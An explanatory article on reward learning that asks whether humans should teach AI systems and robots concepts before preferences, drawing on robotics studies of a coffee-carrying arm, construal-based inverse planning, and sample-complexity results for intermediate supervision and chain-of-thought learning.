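# Should humans teach AI systems new concepts before giving them preferences?

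## Two orders for teaching a system what people want

Reward learning is a family of methods by which a machine infers what people want from their actions or choices, so that engineers don't have to write out the full objective. Engineers use it in household robots, driving and recommender systems, and a version of it trains chatbots. Every preference a machine learns this way depends on some concept. For example, a person can teach a machine to keep a cup away from a laptop only if the machine can tell "near the laptop" from "far from the laptop". People can teach the concept first and then express the preference, or they can express only preferences and leave the machine to form the distinctions it needs. A third option, between these two, is for the machine to learn both at the same time. The order affects how much work people have to do and whether the machine still behaves well when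 someone rearranges the room.

### A cup, a laptop and a reward

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table where a laptop stands, and the robot's owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop. Robotics researchers have used this example for years. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) used it to introduce a method, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still opens with a version of it.

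A concept is a distinction that a system can represent and use, such as "close to the laptop" or "honest". A feature is a concept written as a function that gives each situation a number. Bobu and colleagues wrote a laptop feature that is zero when the robot's hand is at least 30 centimetres horizontally from the laptop and grows as the hand comes closer. A reward function scores behaviour by how well it fits what a person wants. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour, which the owner might give by guiding the arm through a delivery by hand. A preference comparison takes less effort, because she only has to pick the better of two deliveries.

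The simplest reward function in common use is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(path) = w₁ × f₁(path) + w₂ × f₂(path) + …

The features limit what the reward can depend on, and the weights determine how much each feature raises or lowers it. In practice the robot sums the feature values over every moment of the path, but this example uses one number per path. Suppose a path around the laptop scores 0.75 for distance from the laptop, and a path straight across it scores 0.25. If distance is the only feature and has a weight of 2, the two paths earn rewards of 1.5 and 0.5.

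People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the learner also needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A chosen over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The probability of choosing one path over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A path whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen with a probability of about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with about 0.88. Under this rule the owner picks the path round the laptop about 73 times in 100, and the learner can treat the other 27 choices as slips. For demonstrations, the rule covers all the paths the arm could have taken, each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The learner uses the rule to find the reward function that makes the owner's choices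 probable. When the evidence is observed behaviour, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

### Direct, concept-first and joint learning

In direct preference learning, the owner supplies only behaviour or choices. She guides the arm through several complete deliveries. A neural network takes in the raw state (the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table) and outputs a reward. Training adjusts the network until the guided deliveries score higher than other paths, and the robot then plans the path with the highest score. Nobody has taught the network about distance from the laptop, so if the reward depends on that distance, the network must learn both how to compute it and how much it matters from the same deliveries.

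In concept-first learning, the owner teaches the robot in two stages. She first provides data about distance alone, for example by placing the arm directly above the laptop and drawing it away until she is comfortable with the gap. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace. The robot fits a function to several traces and adds it to its list of features. The owner repeats this for any other concept her wishes depend on. She then demonstrates a few deliveries, from which the robot has to learn only the weights.

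Joint learning infers features and weights together. The owner might demonstrate a delivery and also tell the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, and the learner looks for the features and weights that best explain her demonstration and instruction. Searching over both at once is hard. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* recounts that earlier systems therefore alternated between revising the features with the weights fixed and refitting the weights with the features fixed.

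Terminology varies between authors. In the talk *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, Bobu describes learning a representation and a task "jointly" from data sets of human behaviour. Under the definitions above, this is direct learning, because the behaviour is the only evidence for both the representation and the task.

### Why a few demonstrations leave the answer open

The owner's demonstrations might all look alike. In each one, she brings the cup around the laptop and, because it feels safer, keeps it low over the table. Being far from the laptop and being low over the table then always occur together in the robot's recordings. One candidate reward function puts a weight of 2 on distance from the laptop, and another puts a weight of 2 on lowness over the table.

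| Path | Distance from laptop | Lowness over table | Reward if only the laptop matters | Reward if only height matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the laptop, low (demonstrated) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Across the laptop, high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round the laptop, high | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Across the laptop, low | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both functions give the demonstrated path one more point than the high path across the laptop, so both assign it a probability of 0.73 when only those two paths are compared. If the robot assumes the owner could have chosen any of the four paths, both functions give the demonstrated one a probability of 0.37. A hundred more deliveries of the same kind would not break the tie, because each is equally probable under both functions.

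A path that separates the two features does distinguish the two functions. When the owner compares the high path round the laptop with the low path across it, the functions predict opposite answers. The laptop function gives the high path a probability of 0.73, and the other gives it 0.27. If both functions started out equally plausible, one answer in favour of the high path raises the probability of the laptop function to 73 percent, and three raise it to 95 percent.

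Real problems have many more than two candidates. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot handing over a coffee mug, with five features that a person might favour, dislike or ignore. Those five features yield 242 distinct preferences, and they point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information about the person's reward. A network that works from raw states has even more candidates, since it can form features that nobody had in mind. Bobu and colleagues observe that a robot could conclude from one careful delivery that the owner always keeps cups upright, or that she likes curved paths.

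*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that produced this confusion with real people. Twelve participants guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop, while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's list of features included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but not distance from the person's body. Some participants also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to do the same. Others ignored the laptop and took the shortest route that kept the cup away from their bodies, and from one of these demonstrations the robot drew no firm conclusion. From all twelve participants'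 demonstrations combined, the robot inferred that avoiding the laptop was slightly the more likely explanation, but with low confidence.

Ordinary noise was less of a problem. When the same researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the researchers' formula favoured lowering it to the tabletop immediately and keeping it there. A single demonstration gave the robot no clear answer, but all twelve together identified the right feature. More data of the same kind can average out clumsiness, but not a coincidence that runs through all of the data. Such coincidences need not be rare accidents. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that people underemphasise some features because of mental load or because the movement is physically awkward.

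Teaching concepts first does not by itself break the tie between explanations. If an owner teaches the robot both distance from the laptop and height over the table, then gives only low deliveries around the laptop, the weights remain as uncertain as before. The benefit is a shorter list of possible explanations. If she teaches only the laptop concept, height is no longer a candidate, and one delivery may be enough. But the list must include what she cares about. In the 2020 experiment, the robot's short list lacked the one feature the participants cared about, so the robot interpreted their concern for their clothes as concern for the laptop.

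### From hand-written features to taught ones

The question of order arose in robotics because each way of obtaining features had an obvious drawback. In the 2000s, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, Brian Ziebart and others built systems that learned weights for features that engineers had written by hand. A good list of features let a robot learn from little data, but Bobu and colleagues argue that even experts cannot list in advance everything that might matter in a real task. Deep inverse reinforcement learning, which spread from about 2016, instead trained networks on raw states, but it needed large and varied sets of demonstrations to rule out wrong explanations of the demonstrated behavior.

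In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed a middle course, in which a robot whose features could not explain a person's correction would ask for data about the missing feature itself. The 2022 paper extended the idea to robots that start with no features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) then raised the general concern that it is unreasonable to expect a robot's representation to match a person's without deliberate work, and that a mismatch may lead the robot to learn the wrong reward. Concept bottleneck models use a similar idea in image classification, passing every prediction through a layer of named concepts. More recent robotics work uses language for part of the teaching. Hwang and colleagues use it to indicate what matters, and demonstrations to show how to act.

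All of these routes require human effort. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), a doctoral thesis that surveys more than 100 works, concludes that a better-structured representation improves alignment and task performance but always requires more human work. In direct learning, people do that work by collecting task data varied enough to break the coincidences, while with explicit features they build and extend the list of features. The case for concept-first learning therefore depends on whether building the list takes less work than collecting the data, which depends on what the robot already has.

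### Missing, unconnected and distorted concepts

A robot that carries coffee over its owner's laptop may have any of three faults, and each calls for different data.

The robot may lack the concept. If no feature on its list changes with distance from the laptop, no choice of weights can express the preference directly. At best, another feature serves as a proxy, and the robot misinterprets its owner. In Bobu's example, a person pushes the arm of a robot with no concept of personal space away from her body. The robot takes the push as a correction to the angle of the mug and spills the drink. A robot that lacks a concept needs data about it, or enough varied behaviour for a network to learn it unaided.

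Or the robot may have the concept without connecting it to the preference. In the 2022 procedure of Bobu and colleagues, every newly taught feature starts with a weight of zero, so it has no effect on the robot's path until the robot returns to the owner's correction and updates the weight. Teaching the concept again at that point would be wasted effort. Research on classifiers suggests that trained networks are often in a similar condition. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* reports a simple experiment in which standard training already seemed to learn features good enough for new conditions, and the weakness was in the predictor that used them. Uselis and Oh (2025) found that the intermediate layers of classifiers frequently generalise much better to shifted data than the layer just before the output. Neither work deals with human preferences, so they make it plausible that reward models have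 unconnected concepts but don't show how common these are.

The third fault is a distorted concept, where the robot has a feature that passes for "close to the laptop" but tracks something else. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, set a harmless cup next to the laptop and taught several models by moving the robot's arm away. All the models learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, so that only the moved object could explain the change. With this data, one model, which received manually designed measurements of the robot hand's position relative to each object, learned a feature close to the correct one. Two graph-based models marked out too wide an area, and an older method still failed to link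 the feature to the laptop. The researchers generated all the teaching movements themselves, so the experiment shows what models can learn from this kind of data, but not whether ordinary owners would think of moving the laptop.

A concept can also be distorted, meaning too narrow or too broad. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a robot that learns to avoid a laptop when the person means electronic devices in general, so it would still carry water over a phone. Distortion is the hardest of the three faults for an owner to notice, because the robot behaves as she wants as long as the laptop stays in its usual place and no phone lies on the table.

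## Does learning values require shared concepts first?

In the coffee example, the robot lacked a concept that its owner had. A misreading can also happen when a person overlooks something that the machine takes for granted. Starting from cases of this kind, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine has to align its concepts with people's before it can align its values with theirs. This is a much stronger claim than that learning concepts first saves effort.

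### The argument from misread behaviour

The argument begins with the claim that what people value, and what they can value, depends on the concepts they are using to make sense of their situation. For example, someone who has never heard of bike lanes cannot want to keep out of one.

Suppose this person is waiting to cross a busy road and stands in a bike lane, which she thinks is part of the pavement. An observer who assumes that she knows what the lane is for, and that she acts on her wishes, has to conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. He misreads her values because he is wrong about her concepts. Rane and colleagues infer that the two must align their concepts before he can learn her values.

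Standard inverse reinforcement learning can mistake a person's false belief for a preference. It allows for random slips, but it assumes that people plan with a complete and accurate picture of the world. Someone who takes a bike lane for pavement would stand in it every morning, and each morning the observer would become more confident that she wants to stand in a bike lane.

### Planning with a simplified picture

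Rane and colleagues describe what people leave out using a theory from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021). A construal is the simplified picture of a situation that a person uses to plan. In the theory, a living room consists of many small causes and effects: pulling the coffee table moves it, and walking into the couch hurts. A construal includes only some of them. The person makes the best plan she can within that picture but carries it out in the real room, where she may back into the couch she left out.

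Ho and colleagues score a construal by how well its plan works in reality, minus a cost for each thing the person has to keep in mind:

value of a construal = usefulness of its plan − number of things it includes

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver overtaking on a motorway, with one car ahead of her, another in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. Suppose a safe plan is worth 10, a plan that risks a collision is worth 4, and each car she considers takes 1 off the score. If she considers only the car ahead, her plan risks a collision and scores 4 − 1 = 3. If she also considers the car in the passing lane, her plan is safe and scores 10 − 2 = 8. Considering the parked car as well lowers the score to 10 − 3 = 7 without changing her plan, so a sensible driver ignores it.

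Ho and colleagues tested the theory on 161 people, who each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their construals. In a later experiment with 78 people, where some obstacles mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route, the theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered. This is good evidence that people plan with partial pictures, at least in mazes. The researchers leave open how people arrive at a good construal.

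### Inferring reward and construal together

Rane and colleagues used the theory in reverse, to infer a person's construal from her behaviour. In their example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard closed off by buildings. She could walk through some of the buildings, but she doesn't realise they are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

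A standard learner asks which rewards would make her path probable in the world as it really is. In the formulas below, ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward, real world) × P(reward)

The joint learner also asks which world she thought she was in:

P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

An example with invented numbers shows what this changes. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is open to the street and she goes there. On the other two, it is behind buildings and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Suppose also that she goes where she planned 95% of the time, and that all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at the start.

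| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three trips | Joint learner's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.002 | Under 1% |
| Bakery | No | 0.857 | 90% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.045 | 5% |
| Fast food | No | 0.045 | 5% |

The standard learner uses only the two rows in which she knows about the buildings, so it puts the probability that she prefers fast food at 95 percent. From the same three trips, the joint learner puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at about 90 percent. The trip to the open bakery determines this result, because it is hard to explain if she likes fast food better, whereas her not knowing about the unlocked buildings explains the other two trips.

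### Mazes with notches

The experiment by Rane and colleagues had the same structure. Each maze contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks, each three squares wide and three high. Some blocks had light blue squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. The researchers simulated four walkers, one for each combination of which goal it preferred and whether it understood notches, and ran each through three mazes.

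When the walker understood notches, the standard learner and the joint learner did equally well. Their results differed when the walker preferred pink but did not understand notches. This walker reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes and settled for yellow in the others. The joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard learner confidently inferred the wrong preference.

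The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. Seventy percent got the preference right in the hard case, and 98 or 99 percent did in each of the other three. In a peer-reviewed version with the same title, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) added a test comparing the two walkers who did not understand notches. Significantly more people attributed a preference for pink to the walker who had one, as the joint model predicts.

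However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The 70 percent result therefore shows that most people can reason about another person's construal once someone has explained the possibilities, but not that they would think to do so unprompted. Even with the explanation, 30 percent got the hard case wrong.

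Rane and colleagues also report that people's judgements of preference had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the standard model's. Each correlation is calculated from only four scenarios, so a conventional 95 percent interval around 0.757 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which includes 0.970. The two models differ mainly in the hard case, and that single contrast is more informative than the correlations.

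### How large the error can be

The 2023 paper also gives a formula for how much a learner could lose by ignoring construals. It comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied learners whose world works differently from their teacher's. The formula limits the gap in performance between a learner that takes the construal into account and one that does not:

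gap ≤ discount × maximum reward ÷ (1 − discount)² × mismatch

The discount is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mismatch is the total difference between the real probabilities of an action's outcomes and the probabilities the person plans with, measured for the action where this total is largest. It ranges from 0 to 2. If a door always opens but Alice thinks it sticks one time in ten, the mismatch is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

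With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. Rewards between −1 and 1 at every step add up to a discounted total between −10 and 10, so the totals for two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20. A limit of 18 allows a very large gap but doesn't show that one exists. The formula is even less informative for the notches. A walker who thinks a passable square is solid has a mismatch of 2, which puts the limit at 180, nine times the largest possible gap.

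Viano and colleagues' example gives a better idea of the gap's size. In it, an action that always leads the learner to a good outcome sometimes leads the teacher to a bad one. The gap is the mismatch multiplied by discount / (1 − discount), which comes to 1.8 points with the same numbers. That is a fifth of the 9 points a perfect learner would earn, but only a tenth of the maximum the formula gives.

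The set-ups also differ, because Viano and colleagues' teacher acts in a different world, while Alice only believes the world is different. This makes no difference in the notch mazes, because a walker who thinks a square is solid never tries it and so takes the same path as if it were solid. It would matter for the person who forgot the couch, because she still backs into it.

Other mathematical work suggests the same, though it too concerns what can go wrong rather than what usually does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a very mild error in the assumed link between wishes and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that nearly all the usual models lose their guarantee of finding a reward under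 which the right behaviour is best if they are wrong about the effects of actions.

Banerjee and colleagues constructed a case in which no adjustment of the reward seemed to help. Their simulated driver tended to overlook ice and drove across two icy patches about equally often. The researchers gave a standard learner the driver's true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. This bonus did not make the learner behave like a driver who overlooks ice. It drove more erratically, sometimes missed the destination and largely avoided one of the patches.

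### What "first" means

The claim that concepts are a prerequisite can mean two things. One is that an observer cannot be right about a person's values while badly wrong about her concepts. The maze study supports this, at least for cases like the hard one. The other is that somebody has to teach the concepts in an earlier stage. The study doesn't support this, because it involves no teaching. The joint learner infers the construal and the reward at the same time, from the same paths.

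The person who lacks the concept is also the demonstrator, not the machine. Teaching the machine about notches would not have helped the standard learner, which already knew they were passable. It went wrong by assuming that the walker knew too. The useful lesson would have been for the walker, or for the machine about the walker. (A teacher's mistaken beliefs about the machine are a separate problem, which comes up when people try to find out what a robot is missing.)

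It is also doubtful that Alice lacks a concept. She knows what an unlocked door is but is missing a fact about these particular doors. The same goes for several of the everyday cases in the 2023 paper, such as a driver who doesn't see the car in his blind spot or a shopper who doesn't know about a cheaper product. In the mathematics, a construal is a set of expectations about what actions lead to, so a missing fact and a missing concept look alike. But they may need different remedies. One sentence is enough to tell Alice about the doors, while someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may need explanation and examples.

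But the joint learner still needs a set of candidate concepts, from whatever source, before it can infer anything. The researchers had to write in the possibility that the walker did not understand notches before the learner could consider it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the possible construals by hand, and that real situations contain far too many features for that.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, makes a more direct case for teaching a machine concepts. In this paper the machine is the one with the wrong concepts, like an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background. The paper compares this to a young child and an adult sharing out juice. The child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may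 agree that everyone should get the same amount and still quarrel over the glasses. A machine that learned only from the child's choices might infer that she likes tall glasses.

Rane and colleagues also draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or many other things that fit the same evidence. Rane and colleagues take this to show that using the same words doesn't guarantee sharing the same concepts. But the argument applies equally to teaching concepts first, since a lesson made of words and examples also fits many concepts. They respond that certainty isn't needed, and that a machine should understand a concept as well as a reasonable person could expect another person to. Two people can talk about apples, for example, even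 if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a sharp green one.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives a more recent, conditional version of the ordering claim. It holds that aligning values depends on first aligning the representations that people and machines use, but accepts that training on preferences works where those representations are already shared. On this view, whether to teach concepts first depends on what a particular machine already represents.

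### Preferences as evidence about concepts

If Alice's three trips reveal both what she wants and what she has overlooked, a learner may be able to pick up concepts from preferences without separate teaching. Banerjee and colleagues showed that this can work for attention. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of noticing other vehicles, in ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings. Their method reliably recovered these habits from about twelve minutes of driving per driver. However, the researchers gave the method what the drivers wanted, so it had to infer only their habits of attention, not both together.

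In a simpler driving world, they also found that some habits are hard to detect from behavior. It was easy to infer that a simulated driver tended to ignore traffic cones, but harder to infer the same about parked cars, because hitting one had such serious consequences that the drivers usually paid attention to them anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is consistent with any reward if the observer can assume anything about how the person plans. If Alice eats fast food, she may like it and plan well, or she may prefer the bakery and plan so perversely that she always gets what she likes least. More observation cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour everywhere. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the perverse one is about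 as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler than both. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people plan that can't be learned from watching them.

The joint learner in the maze study relied on such an assumption, namely that the walker plans sensibly given how she pictures the maze. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a more general version, that people make reasonable use of their limited time and attention. They think this assumption may avoid the problem that makes relying on simplicity fail. They also think that a machine could in principle infer concepts such as helpfulness from people's decisions, but that decisions alone may carry too little information. Language models may already have approximate versions of many such concepts because they learn from a great deal of human text.

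Preferences can therefore reveal concepts, but only to a learner that has suitable candidate concepts and a reasonable assumption about planning. The candidates need not be the person's own concepts. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, proved that it can be enough if the person's features can be calculated by multiplying the learner's features by fixed numbers and adding the results. Suppose a robot's owner treats closeness to electronic devices as one feature, the sum of closeness to the laptop and closeness to the phone, and gives it a weight of −2. A robot with separate laptop and phone features can always match her preferences by giving each a weight of −2, even if it has no concept of electronics. A robot with only the laptop feature cannot always match them.

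The translation must also account for what the person believes she is seeing. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that attributes their approval to what the hand did will learn to hover in front of balls, while one that attributes it to what they believed will learn that they want the ball grasped. Even then, the learner may remain unsure of the weights unless the situations people judge vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur, as happened when every cup that went round the laptop also stayed low.

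### Values in the choice of concepts

Another objection is that although a person's concepts shape what she can value, her values also determine which concepts she uses. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the value of a construal depends on how useful its plan is, which depends on what the person wants. With a different goal in the same maze, she would notice different obstacles.

An owner who teaches her robot "distance from the laptop" but says nothing about the houseplants has also told it something about what matters. A reasonable reply, for physical features like this one, is that choosing a feature tells the robot that it may matter but not how much, and the robot can learn a weight of zero if it doesn't. She can also teach more features than she expects to need. The danger is that she will leave out something that matters, so whoever chooses the features has more influence than someone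 who only compares deliveries.

The reply is weaker for concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Philosophers call these thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. A person who teaches a machine which statements are honest is already teaching it part of what she values, so teaching concepts overlaps with teaching preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example that reverses the order. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to estimate what the person being helped was trying to achieve and whether the action brought it closer. A machine therefore needs some ability to infer people's goals before it can have the concept of helpfulness. A strict rule of teaching concepts first would make helpfulness impossible to teach, although a person could still start with simpler concepts and use the preferences learned from them to build up to it.

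### Concepts that change

People also revise their concepts as they think. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than starting with a finished list. An owner who first wants the cup kept away from the laptop may decide, on reflection, that she cares about anything a spill would ruin. If the robot learned the first concept in a separate stage and then treated it as settled, it would keep protecting only the laptop.

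In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues treat the alignment of concepts as ongoing. They point out that people adjust their understanding of each other's words throughout a conversation, and they want machines to do the same. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider field, likewise describes alignment as a repeated process in which people and machines adapt to each other, and warns that people may drift away from their own values as they adapt. A machine that teaches its user new concepts could cause such drift, so the user needs to be able to check the changes as well.

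Keeping concepts separate from weights lets a learner update one without relearning the other. If Alice finds out that the buildings are unlocked, her route changes but her taste in coffee does not, so the learner can revise its estimate of her construal and keep its estimate of her reward. A learner that had only learned "Alice goes to the fast-food restaurant" would have to start again.

Existing methods can't yet do much of this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on imperfect human behaviour assumed a person's way of acting stays fixed over time. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a driver chooses one construal at the start of each drive and keeps it to the end, so the model can't represent someone who notices the ice halfway through the drive.

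## How much data does teaching in stages save?

A learner can sometimes work out concepts and preferences from the same behaviour, so teaching concepts first is not always necessary, but it may still need less data. Recent mathematical work shows how large the saving can be, and most of it comes from the extra labels in the concept lessons rather than from teaching them first.

### Changing the order and adding labels

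Suppose the owner of the coffee-carrying robot has recorded 200 deliveries. She could change only their order, so that the robot trains first on deliveries across a nearly empty table and later on deliveries across a cluttered one. Researchers call such an order a curriculum. Or she could mark the moments in the recordings when the cup was near the laptop. This is intermediate supervision, which means labeling the steps or concepts between the input and the final answer.

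Concept-first teaching usually changes both what information the robot gets and when it gets it. A feature trace gives the robot information that the deliveries may not contain, and the robot receives it before learning any weights. If the robot then needs fewer deliveries, either change could be the reason.

The standard definition of a curriculum keeps them apart. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, trace it to Bengio and colleagues, who described a curriculum as a series of changes in emphasis:

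emphasis on an example at stage t ∝ weight at stage t × its frequency in the full training data

Early stages give weight to a few easy examples. An example's weight never falls from one stage to the next, and in the last stage the learner trains on the full data, unchanged. The definition doesn't involve adding labels. Wang and colleagues summarize the many experiments on whether teaching in stages helps as "yes, but not always".

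### Checking rare failures in parts

An early argument for intermediate labels came from research on self-driving cars. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares two designs. In one, a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. In the other, engineers build the system from parts with a clear meaning, such as one that detects vehicles and another that responds to those in a dangerous position.

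Their argument is about very rare failures. If a car makes a serious mistake in one video frame out of 100 million, testers have to go through 100 million frames on average before they see one. With far fewer, they can't tell this car from one that fails half as often. The number of frames they need is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

Parts make the problem easier because this kind of failure needs two things to go wrong together. Another vehicle has to be in a dangerous position, and the detector has to miss it:

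P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than other vehicles. They find this reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see, and because unusual vehicles more often stand at the roadside than directly ahead. With this assumption,

P(failure) ≤ P(dangerous position) × P(miss)

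Both probabilities on the right are much larger than their product, so testers can estimate them from much less data. Suppose they label 1.5 million frames, find a vehicle in a dangerous position in one frame out of 1,000, and find no misses. The paper's formula gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90 million. To reach the same confidence by testing the car as a whole, they would need about 1.1 billion frames without a failure.

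The labelled frames, however, cannot confirm the assumption. Only about 1,500 of them show a dangerous vehicle, and detecting all of those vehicles shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 100 dangerous vehicles. If its few misses all involved dangerous vehicles, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Most of the saving therefore comes from what the engineers already know about roads, which the labels let them use. The argument is also about checking a finished system, so it makes a saving in training plausible but does not measure one.

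### Showing every step or only the answer

The question took a new form with language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model often writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. A teacher can show it whole chains or only the answers.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a simple model. A rule reads a string of zeros and ones, adds one digit to the end, and repeats the process on the longer string. After T steps, the last digit is the answer. One learner sees only the starting strings and the answers, while the other also sees every digit in between. The theory assumes that a single rule from a known class produces all the added digits, that the teacher never makes a mistake, and that the test questions come from the same source as the training questions.

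The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For example, the rules that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

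Joshi and colleagues proved that without the steps, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T, and that some classes do need that many. When the learner sees the steps, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the logarithm, so a learner that sees the steps needs no more examples for a long chain than for a short one. They also showed that without the steps, the number can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the class. For a VC dimension of 10, an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, ignoring constants, a learner needs up to 10 × 100 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 examples without the steps and about 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 with them.

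The bound of Hanneke and colleagues included another factor that can be very large for some classes. In November 2026, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser reached the best possible rate for zeros and ones with a simple method, in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. The method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each digit. The vote is right at all 100 steps if most predictors are right at each step, even if every predictor makes a mistake somewhere, whereas a single predictor would have to make no mistakes.

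Seeing the steps helps this much because a chain of 100 steps contains 100 examples of the same rule. Concept-first teaching usually lacks this advantage, because working out the distance from a laptop and deciding how much that distance matters are different tasks. Joshi and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one by Malach, in which every step has its own rule. In Malach's model, the number of examples needed grows with T even when the learner sees every step, and learning from answers alone takes at most a logarithmic factor more.

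| What the learner sees | Growth with T when all steps share one rule | Growth with T when each step has its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | Anything from none to proportional | At most about proportional |
| Every step | None | Proportional |

The largest guaranteed savings in this theory therefore apply to long chains of similar steps. A robot that learns two or three unrelated concepts has to save data another way, such as through labels that are more informative than answers.

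### What one labelled example is worth

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures the value of intermediate labels by how quickly they expose a wrong rule. Suppose the robot has a candidate rule that makes the area "near the laptop" too wide. When the owner compares two deliveries, this rule picks the wrong one only once in 100 comparisons, because the delivery that stays further from the laptop usually wins under either definition. But if she also marks which deliveries came near the laptop, the rule's answers differ from her marks in a quarter of the examples.

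The information in an example is the negative logarithm of the chance that the wrong rule fits everything the learner sees:

- answer only: −ln 0.99 = 0.01
- answer and label: −ln 0.75 = 0.29

One labelled example therefore does as much to rule out this mistake as about 29 unlabelled ones. The total number of examples needed depends on the seriously wrong rule that is hardest to rule out. Labels that are unrelated to the answers don't reduce that total.

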